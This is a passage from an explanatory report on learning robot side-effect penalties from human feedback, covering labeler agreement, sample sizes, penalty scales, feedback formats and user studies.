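| Li and colleagues | Better of two repair plans | 130 | Not reported | κ = 0.15 |
| Tang and colleagues | Phone agents' responses, representative cases | 158 | 86.1% | κ = 0.781 |
| Tang and colleagues | Phone agents' responses, borderline cases | 40 | 85.0% | κ = 0.748 |
| Shang and colleagues | Whether an action was safe | 84 | 88.9% | α = 0.759 |
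| Shang and colleagues | Type of action | 77 | 78.4% | α = 0.729 |
| Shang and colleagues | How far the agent recognized the risk | 82 | 63.8% | α = 0.512 |

The phone raters agreed almost as well on borderline cases as on representative ones, but there were only 40 borderline cases, so the true kappa for them could plausibly be from 0.57 to 0.91. Shang and colleagues' raters agreed least about risk recognition, which the researchers consider more subjective. The rubric described four levels of recognition, but raters still had to decide whether an agent had treated a risk as a reason for concern or merely mentioned it.

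The studies had people judge different things, so the gap between 0.15 and figures around 0.75 doesn't measure the effect of rubrics. Li and colleagues' participants also had written definitions of all eight qualities, but they had to decide for themselves how much speed should count against thoroughness. Other raters had rules that settled the hardest choices in advance. The phone raters had a rule stating when an agent must ask its user before acting, and Shang and colleagues defined safety as avoiding one specified risk, not as satisfying every privacy or security policy that might apply.

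Tang and colleagues show how much such a rule can affect safety labels. Their strict rule requires an agent to ask the user whenever it may need further permission, while a looser rule lets it act directly if the original instruction gives enough authority. The researchers relabeled 200 responses from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, under the looser rule. The share labeled safe fell from 62.5% to 36.0%, and the share labeled unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34.0%, presumably because needless questions now counted as the wrong choice. Two raters could agree perfectly under either rule, but their agreement would not show which rule users would prefer.

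A rubric can therefore remove legitimate differences in judgment as well as errors. Defining "severe" as damage the owner can't repair prevents people from misunderstanding the word, but a rule that water on a wall is always "mild" replaces their opinion with the designer's. Suppose half of all owners consider a wet wall mild and half consider it severe. Labelers who follow the wet-wall rule might reach a kappa close to 1, but the robot would still annoy half of its owners.

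Researchers can find out what kind of variation a rubric removes by having the same people label the same effects twice without it and twice with it. If the rubric makes each person more consistent with their own earlier labels, it has reduced error or ambiguity. If each person was already consistent and the rubric only makes people agree with one another, it has probably overridden their preferences or imposed a common scoring method. Chen and Zhang compared ratings with and without guidelines but used different people for each, so they could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind or was just following instructions.

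A rubric is sometimes meant to override individual preferences. For example, a company can reasonably decide for everyone that a phone agent shouldn't spend a user's money without permission, even if a particular labeler wouldn't mind. But for most household side effects, such as a damp wall, whether the effect matters is largely up to the person who lives with it. A label that records only the company's rule leaves out that person's opinion.

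## How much human feedback a learned penalty needs

A robot can learn an owner's opinion only by asking for it, and different owners' labels will sometimes conflict. If the conflicts come from mistakes, a designer can resolve them by asking more people, and can use kappa, a measure of agreement between labelers, to estimate roughly how many.

### How many people to ask about one side effect

Suppose people label side effects as acceptable or unacceptable, and half of the effects really are acceptable. Everyone would agree about each effect if nobody made mistakes, but each person independently gives the wrong label with probability e, the label noise. Two people's labels match when both are right or both are wrong, so

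pₒ = (1 − e)² + e²

Two people who labeled at random would match half the time, so pₑ = 0.5 and

κ = (pₒ − 0.5) / 0.5 = (1 − 2e)²

Now suppose the designer asks n people and adopts the majority's label. On average, a share 1 − e of them are right. The majority can be wrong only if this share drops to a half or less, which is 0.5 − e below its average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results can stray, puts the probability of such a drop at no more than

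exp(−2n(0.5 − e)²) = exp(−n·κ/2)

To be 95% sure of the right label, the designer therefore needs to ask at most about 6/κ people. Halving κ doubles this limit. The table uses three values of κ from the previous section: 0.15 for choices between repair plans, 0.55 for the error rate on controversial kidney questions and 0.75 for labels based on a rubric.

| Kappa | Label noise | People needed according to the bound | People needed by exact calculation |
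|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 31% | 40 | 17 |
| 0.55 | 13% | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7% | 8 | 3 |

The bound is cautious because it must hold in every case. Adding up the probabilities of every wrong majority gives the exact figures. At a kappa of 0.15, 15 people would almost be enough, with a 5.6% risk of error. *Minority Reports* (2025), a paper on balancing the cost and quality of labels, uses a sharper rate, which is (1 − κ)^(n/2) in terms of kappa. This lowers the bounds from 40 and 8 people to 37 and 5.

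These numbers are illustrative, since none of the three kappas comes from balanced yes/no labels of side effects. They also apply to one effect at a time, so a designer who is 95% sure of each label should expect about one wrong label in every 20 effects. Requiring 95% confidence that all 20 labels are right would double the bound from 40 people per effect to 80.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that majority voting also treats everyone as equally reliable and their errors as random, although it often works well anyway. If the designer knows how reliable each person is, *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) describes the best possible method, which gives more weight to reliable people's votes. For example, someone with 7% label noise is right about 13 times for each mistake. Two people with 31% noise who agree are right about five times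 for each time they are both wrong. If these two disagree with the more reliable person, the designer should side with the more reliable person.

The assumption that people make errors independently is harder to fix. If a description omits that water will stain the wall, all 17 people may call the effect harmless, and asking another 17 would not help.

Extra labels for one effect also leave less money for labeling other effects. With 340 labels, a designer can ask 17 people about each of 20 effects or three people about each of 113. At a kappa of 0.15, a majority of three is wrong 22% of the time, so the survey of 113 effects would mislabel about 25 of them.

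### When more labels do not help

The calculation fails when people want different things. A kappa of 0.15 can also arise without any mistakes, if 69% of owners find an effect acceptable and 31% do not. A designer who asks 17 owners will again have a 95% chance of finding the more popular answer, but the robot will then act against the wishes of nearly a third of its owners. Asking 1,000 people would make the designer more certain of the majority's opinion without helping anyone in the minority.

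Pooling has had this effect on other kinds of data. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared each person's labels with the majority's in eight labeling tasks. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 people had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. Some of them may just have been careless or misunderstood the task.

A designer can check whether disagreement follows a pattern, such as a split between people with and without pets. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined how many people have to label each item before researchers can reliably estimate how polarized such groups are. The estimates improved little beyond 20 people per item. Correcting mistakes at a kappa of 0.15 already takes 17, so the check would require few additional people. But some uncertainty remained however many people labeled each item, and a designer can find only groups defined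 by traits that someone has recorded.

### Turning a severity label into a penalty

Even if people agreed perfectly on severity, what a robot should do would still depend on the penalty assigned to each level. Anand and Saisubramanian convert the labels none, mild and severe into penalties of 0, 5 and 10. If avoiding a side effect takes seven extra moves, each with a penalty of 1, the robot will take the detour to avoid a severe effect, because 7 is less than 10, but not to avoid a mild one.

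Nobody who supplied the labels chose 5 or 10. Other numbers that preserve the order of the labels lead to different behavior:

| Penalties for none, mild and severe | Detour to avoid a mild effect? | Detour to avoid a severe effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | No | Yes |
| 0, 8, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 2, 5 | No | No |

The last row is plausible. In a driving simulation, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein set the penalty at 2 for a bumpy ride through a shallow pothole and 5 for hitting a deep one, which may damage the car. With those penalties, a car would hit two shallow potholes to avoid one deep one. With penalties of 5 and 10, both options would carry the same penalty.

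The feedback format can change the penalty too. When a person only approves or disapproves, Anand and Saisubramanian's robot treats every disapproved action as severe. An owner who thinks a dirty rug is a mild problem could give it a penalty of 5 by choosing the label "mild", 10 by disapproving, or 0 by approving. The robot would take the seven-move detour only after the disapproval, although the owner's opinion was the same each time.

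With a slack limit, the size of a penalty doesn't affect whether the robot takes the detour. The robot takes it to avoid any effect with a penalty above zero if the slack is at least 7, and never takes it otherwise. Penalty sizes still matter when the robot has to choose between several mild effects and one severe effect.

### Questions that could set the numbers

Designers could replace these arbitrary numbers with owners' answers to questions about trade-offs. The most direct question is how long a detour the owner would accept to avoid a particular effect. If the owner would accept four extra moves but not eight, the penalty lies between 4 and 8. Each further question can halve the range, so four accurate answers would narrow a range of 0 to 16 to a single unit.

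People will sometimes answer inconsistently, especially when the detour is about as bad as the side effect. Those mistakes should do little harm, because the owner would be nearly as happy with either route. A mistake about whether to take a two-move detour to avoid breaking a vase would matter more, but people are less likely to make it.

A designer could set the ratio between the penalties for mild and severe effects by asking owners to compare quantities. Penalties of 5 and 10 imply that two mild effects are as bad as one severe effect. The designer could ask an owner whether they would rather have two dirty rugs or one broken vase, then change the number of rugs until the answer changed.

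Designers can also estimate a penalty by comparing what people would pay to avoid a side effect with what they would pay to save time. Willingness to buy the 2021 survey's $10 protective sheet implies that a buyer values dry walls at 19 cents or more per cleaning, assuming weekly use for a year. If the same buyer would also pay 5 cents for the robot to finish a minute earlier, the penalty for a wet wall should be at least 3.8 minutes. The estimate would be convincing only if people actually made both payments.

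Ratings can help if people rate whole trips instead of isolated effects. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* uses only the order of ratings, so it doesn't assume that the gap between "bad" and "neutral" equals the gap between "neutral" and "good". If an owner rates a dirty rug below a clean one, that doesn't show how much worse it is. But if the owner rates a slow, clean delivery above one that was seven moves faster and dirtied the rug, the penalty for the dirt must be more than 7.

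### Feedback budgets in simulation

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested how much feedback a simulated robot needed to stop pushing a box over the wrong surfaces on a 15-by-15 grid. They allowed up to 7,000 queries, each about one action in one situation. Both exact penalties and strict approvals reduced side effects substantially after 500 randomly chosen queries. Corrections required fewer queries because each correction also supplied an acceptable action. Demonstrations didn't always reduce side effects, even with more feedback, because they contained few examples of harmful actions.

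When every route caused some harm, strict approval worked less well, because the robot could not choose the lesser harm.

A budget of 500 may reflect how the robot chose its questions more than how much it had to learn. The learning program used only two facts about each situation, whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on, so there were only six possible combinations. A robot that asked about each combination once, instead of about random squares, could have learned nearly everything from a few accurate answers. At a kappa of 0.15, asking 17 people about each combination would take 102 labels.

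Real homes are more complicated. Ten yes/no facts, such as whether a surface is washable or an object belongs to a guest, produce 1,024 combinations. A robot would have to assume that many combinations are alike, and the number of labels it needed would depend as much on that assumption as on how much people agreed.

More feedback cannot make up for information missing from the robot's description of its surroundings. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the description of each square, the robot learned less well from every feedback format. A person would disapprove of pushing the box on a rug and approve of pushing it on bare floor, but the robot could not tell the two surfaces apart and would record contradictory answers about the same action.

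Saisubramanian and Zilberstein found that even with 500 items of feedback, a simulated robot caused about as many side effects as one with no feedback if it did not apply the feedback to unseen situations. The robot followed a route while a person approved or disapproved each action, then planned a new route without the disapproved actions. A robot that did not generalize would avoid the part of a rug that the person had disapproved of crossing and cross another part, which could be just as bad or worse.

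Applying the feedback to similar situations helped. But in a later version of the experiment, Saisubramanian and colleagues found that a robot that did this still did not reduce side effects. Its description of the room left out the surface type. It also had no slack for a longer route, so when obeying the feedback would have required one, it ignored the feedback and returned to its original plan.

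In both versions, changing the room worked better. After observing at most five of the robot's routes, a simulated user could choose a change that prevented the harm, such as covering the rug. This approach may save even more feedback for a fleet. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated up to 300 cars, each allowed 500 items of feedback, for a total of up to 150,000. They considered it impractical for people to oversee every car. Filling the potholes would help all the cars at once, but the repairs would cost money.

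### Teaching a robot arm

Real people, unlike simulated ones, can get bored or misunderstand a question. In 2026, Anand, Saisubramanian and three colleagues published a fuller version of their paper in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, with an experiment in which 30 people taught a real robot. The participants were 18 to 72 years old, and most had no hands-on experience with robots. The robot, a Kinova arm, had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box to separate bins without hitting the objects on the table, some of which were fragile.

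The researchers decided in advance how severe each collision was. Hitting a fragile object was mild if the arm was carrying the toy and severe if it was carrying the box. Hitting a sturdy object with the box was mild. The results therefore show how well people could teach the robot the researchers' standard, not how severe those people considered the collisions.

Participants used four feedback formats:

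- **Approval:** They watched a simulated action and answered yes or no to whether it was safe.
- **Correction:** They watched a simulated action and, if it was unsafe, moved the real arm to show a safe alternative.
- **Demonstration:** They guided the real arm to a safe position without first seeing what the robot planned to do.
- **Ranking:** They watched two simulated actions and chose the safer one.

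In each session of about an hour, participants first practiced every format on four questions. They rated how much effort each format took and how likely they would be to answer a question in that format. They then trained the robot four times, using a different method of choosing questions each time. The order of the methods varied.

The researchers' own method asked more questions in the kinds of situation where the robot's predictions had been wrong. It chose feedback formats based on how much the robot could learn from them, how likely the participant was to answer, and how much effort answering would take. One variant of this method asked about random situations instead, and another used only demonstrations. The remaining method, by Ghosal and colleagues (2023), chose formats based on how reliably a person gave each kind of feedback. After each round of training, the robot carried out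 the task and participants rated it.

| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty after learning (standard error) | Workload, from 1 to 7 | Perceived competence, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen situations and formats | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Chosen situations, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 | 5.88 |
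| Random situations, chosen formats | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 | 5.88 |

The robot's average penalty was about three times as high when it asked about random situations instead of choosing which ones to ask about. It did nearly as badly when it relied on demonstrations.

The advantage over Ghosal and colleagues' method is much less certain. With their method, every participant's robot ended with a penalty of exactly 5, presumably from one mild collision. The new method averaged 3.83, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.3, which includes 5. The standard error implies a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the new method must have worked very well for some participants and badly for others. A manufacturer might prefer a predictable penalty of 5 to a slightly lower average.

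The researchers had only weak evidence for their conclusion that their method reduced workload. The only significant difference between two methods was that random situations took less effort than Ghosal and colleagues' method (p = 0.033). Random situations had both the lowest workload and the worst results, so participants who found the robot's questions easy were not necessarily teaching it well.

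Approval had the lowest workload of the formats, at 2.11, and demonstration the highest, at 2.62. This was the only significant difference between formats. Participants also rated how well the researchers' method matched their preferences, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.79 for its choice of formats and 3.14 for its choice of situations, both below the midpoint of 4. These ratings did not differ significantly between methods.

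The experiment is still much better evidence about people than the same paper's simulations, in which a program supplied the feedback and picked only from the safe actions. An earlier version by Anand and Saisubramanian had only simulations. The published version still assumes that people answer accurately, but identifies biased feedback as an unsolved problem. Its simulated budgets also don't translate directly into numbers of answers. In the earlier version, each round of questions used budget equal to its assumed effort, so a budget of 400 did not mean 400 answers.

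### Ten questions about a coffee mug

A robot that can identify what it has failed to learn can ask about that directly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this idea in *Asking Smarter Questions* with a simulated arm carrying a mug of coffee. The arm had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. Earlier demonstrations had failed to teach it about the laptop or the person.

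In some conditions, the robot started with an "informed prior", which kept what the robot had learned well from the demonstrations, discarded its conclusions about the poorly taught feature, and assumed that irrelevant objects such as an apple did not matter. In some conditions, the robot also told participants which feature it was unsure about and asked them to concentrate on it.

Twelve people tried all four combinations. In each, they answered ten questions about the laptop task and ten about the person task, and each question asked them to choose the better of two simulated movements. The informed prior and the explanation both significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Both effects were very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.92 for the prior and 0.87 for the explanation.

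Ten answers were enough to show an improvement because the robot already knew most of the task. The researchers also told participants which four goals mattered and told the robot which feature it had missed. In a home, the robot would have to identify the missing feature itself, and a mistake could make it discard something it had learned correctly.

In simulations where the robot did have to make the diagnosis, the informed prior improved performance over a standard method by an average of 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. The benefit was generally greatest when the robot could ask only a few questions.

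Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload, but participants did not significantly prefer them (p = 0.231). One person liked getting a hint about what to look at. Another liked balancing the features without help, and a third was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

This last complaint points to a problem for learning penalties. If a robot asks an owner to look only at the rug, the answer can show that less dirt is better, but not how many extra moves a clean rug is worth. Similarly, in simulations where the demonstrations had missed only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The robot kept learning about that feature but learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the question once the robot has learned the basics.

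### What each answer gives and costs

People can also explain their choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 36 people compared pairs of imaginary mushrooms using a scoring rule the researchers gave them. One group only chose the better mushroom. Another also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, such as by color and smell. The last group did both and described in words which features mattered.

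Each person answered 30 questions. The descriptions led to the most accurate models, especially when few features affected the score. Comparing every feature took people longer and frustrated them more than simply choosing a mushroom. Adding a description to the choice did not significantly increase time or frustration, although with 12 people per group the study could have missed a moderate increase.

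The gain depends on assuming that any feature people don't mention is irrelevant to the choice they are explaining. This is reasonable for mushrooms with six listed features. But an owner who explains a choice by mentioning the vase may not have noticed the rug, and the robot would then conclude that the rug didn't matter.

| Answer | What the robot learns | What it misses or has to assume | Cost to people |
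|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether one action is acceptable | Misses severity | Lowest workload in the Kinova study |
| Correction | One acceptable action | Assumes the alternatives are unacceptable | Not significantly more work than approval, but needs supervision |
| Demonstration | One acceptable action | Assumes any other action is harmful | More work than approval |
| Choice between two movements | Which one is better | Misses whether either is acceptable | Less physical effort than demonstrations |
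| Choice with one feature named | How people judge that feature | Misses its importance relative to others | Less work than a choice without the explanation |
| Choice plus a comparison of every feature | Which features people prefer | Assumes the features add up to an overall judgment | More time and frustration |
| Choice, comparison and description | Which features matter | Assumes unmentioned features are irrelevant | No significant increase over a simple choice |
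| Rating of a whole movement | Its place in an order | Misses the size of the gaps | Average workload of 2.05 out of 7 |

Merker and colleagues compared their participants, who chose between robot movements, with 12 people from an earlier study who had demonstrated movements by moving a robot arm by hand. On a 100-point scale, physical demand averaged 3.8 for choices and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for choices and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant. Choosing between movements may therefore take less physical effort than demonstrating them, without greatly reducing mental effort.

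Feedback that is easier to give does not always mean less work overall. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that yes/no ratings are quick but carry so little detail that a robot needs more of them. The workload scores above describe how demanding a session felt, not how long each answer took, so they can't be used to determine how many approvals are worth one demonstration. A longer session may also produce worse answers, since people who approve many actions show signs of fatigue.

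### One penalty for everyone or one for each user

The next table compares pooled and personal penalties by how many owners would get a robot that treats a side effect as they really want. The comparison covers three explanations from the previous section for a kappa of 0.15. The pooled penalty comes from a very large number of people, and each personal penalty comes from the owner's own yes/no labels.

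| Reason for the disagreement | Pooled penalty | One label from each owner | Three labels from each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% label noise, everyone wants the same | Nearly 100% | 69% | 78% |
| 13% label noise, preferences split 76–24 | 76% | 87% | 95% |
| No label noise, preferences split 69–31 | 69% | 100% | 100% |

The same kappa can therefore support opposite decisions. If all the disagreement is error, personal penalties would give many owners a robot that follows their mistakes. If only half as much of it is error as in the first row, a single label from each owner does better than the pooled penalty. The three-label figures assume that an owner's errors are independent, which is doubtful if the owner remembers the previous answer.

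Designers can combine the two approaches by starting every robot with the pooled penalty and adjusting it to the owner's answers. In the middle row, if an owner gives the less popular answer once, there is a 68% chance that they really hold the minority view and didn't just make a mistake. If they give the same answer again, the chance rises to 93%. In the first row, nobody really holds the minority view, so the robot should keep the pooled penalty however often the owner objects. Designers therefore need to estimate label noise to decide how a robot should respond to a complaint, and they can only do that by asking questions more than once.

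Personal penalties need not require an unreasonable amount of feedback. Three labels for each of 20 kinds of side effect would be 60 answers per household. In the user study from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people each gave 100 ratings for one or both of two simulated robots, and the researchers trained separate models for each person. The participants used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often disagreed, but robots trained on their ratings performed only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ratings. The researchers measured how well the robots moved but did not measure how well each robot satisfied the person who had rated it.

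A new owner may not want to answer even 60 questions before the robot cleans a floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe tolerance as one of a fixed set of values, so a manufacturer could offer a few settings, such as careful, normal and fast, and use each owner's first answers to choose between them. The robot would then only have to learn which setting suits the owner, instead of a separate penalty for every effect. This would work poorly for someone who is strict about rugs and relaxed about walls.

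A personal penalty suits side effects that fall on the person who sets it. An owner can reasonably decide how much dirt to accept on their own rug for a faster delivery. But a driver who doesn't mind splashing pedestrians should not be able to set the penalty for splashing to zero. For harm to other people, a manufacturer would need to set a shared minimum penalty, based on labels from the people harmed, that owners could raise but not lower.
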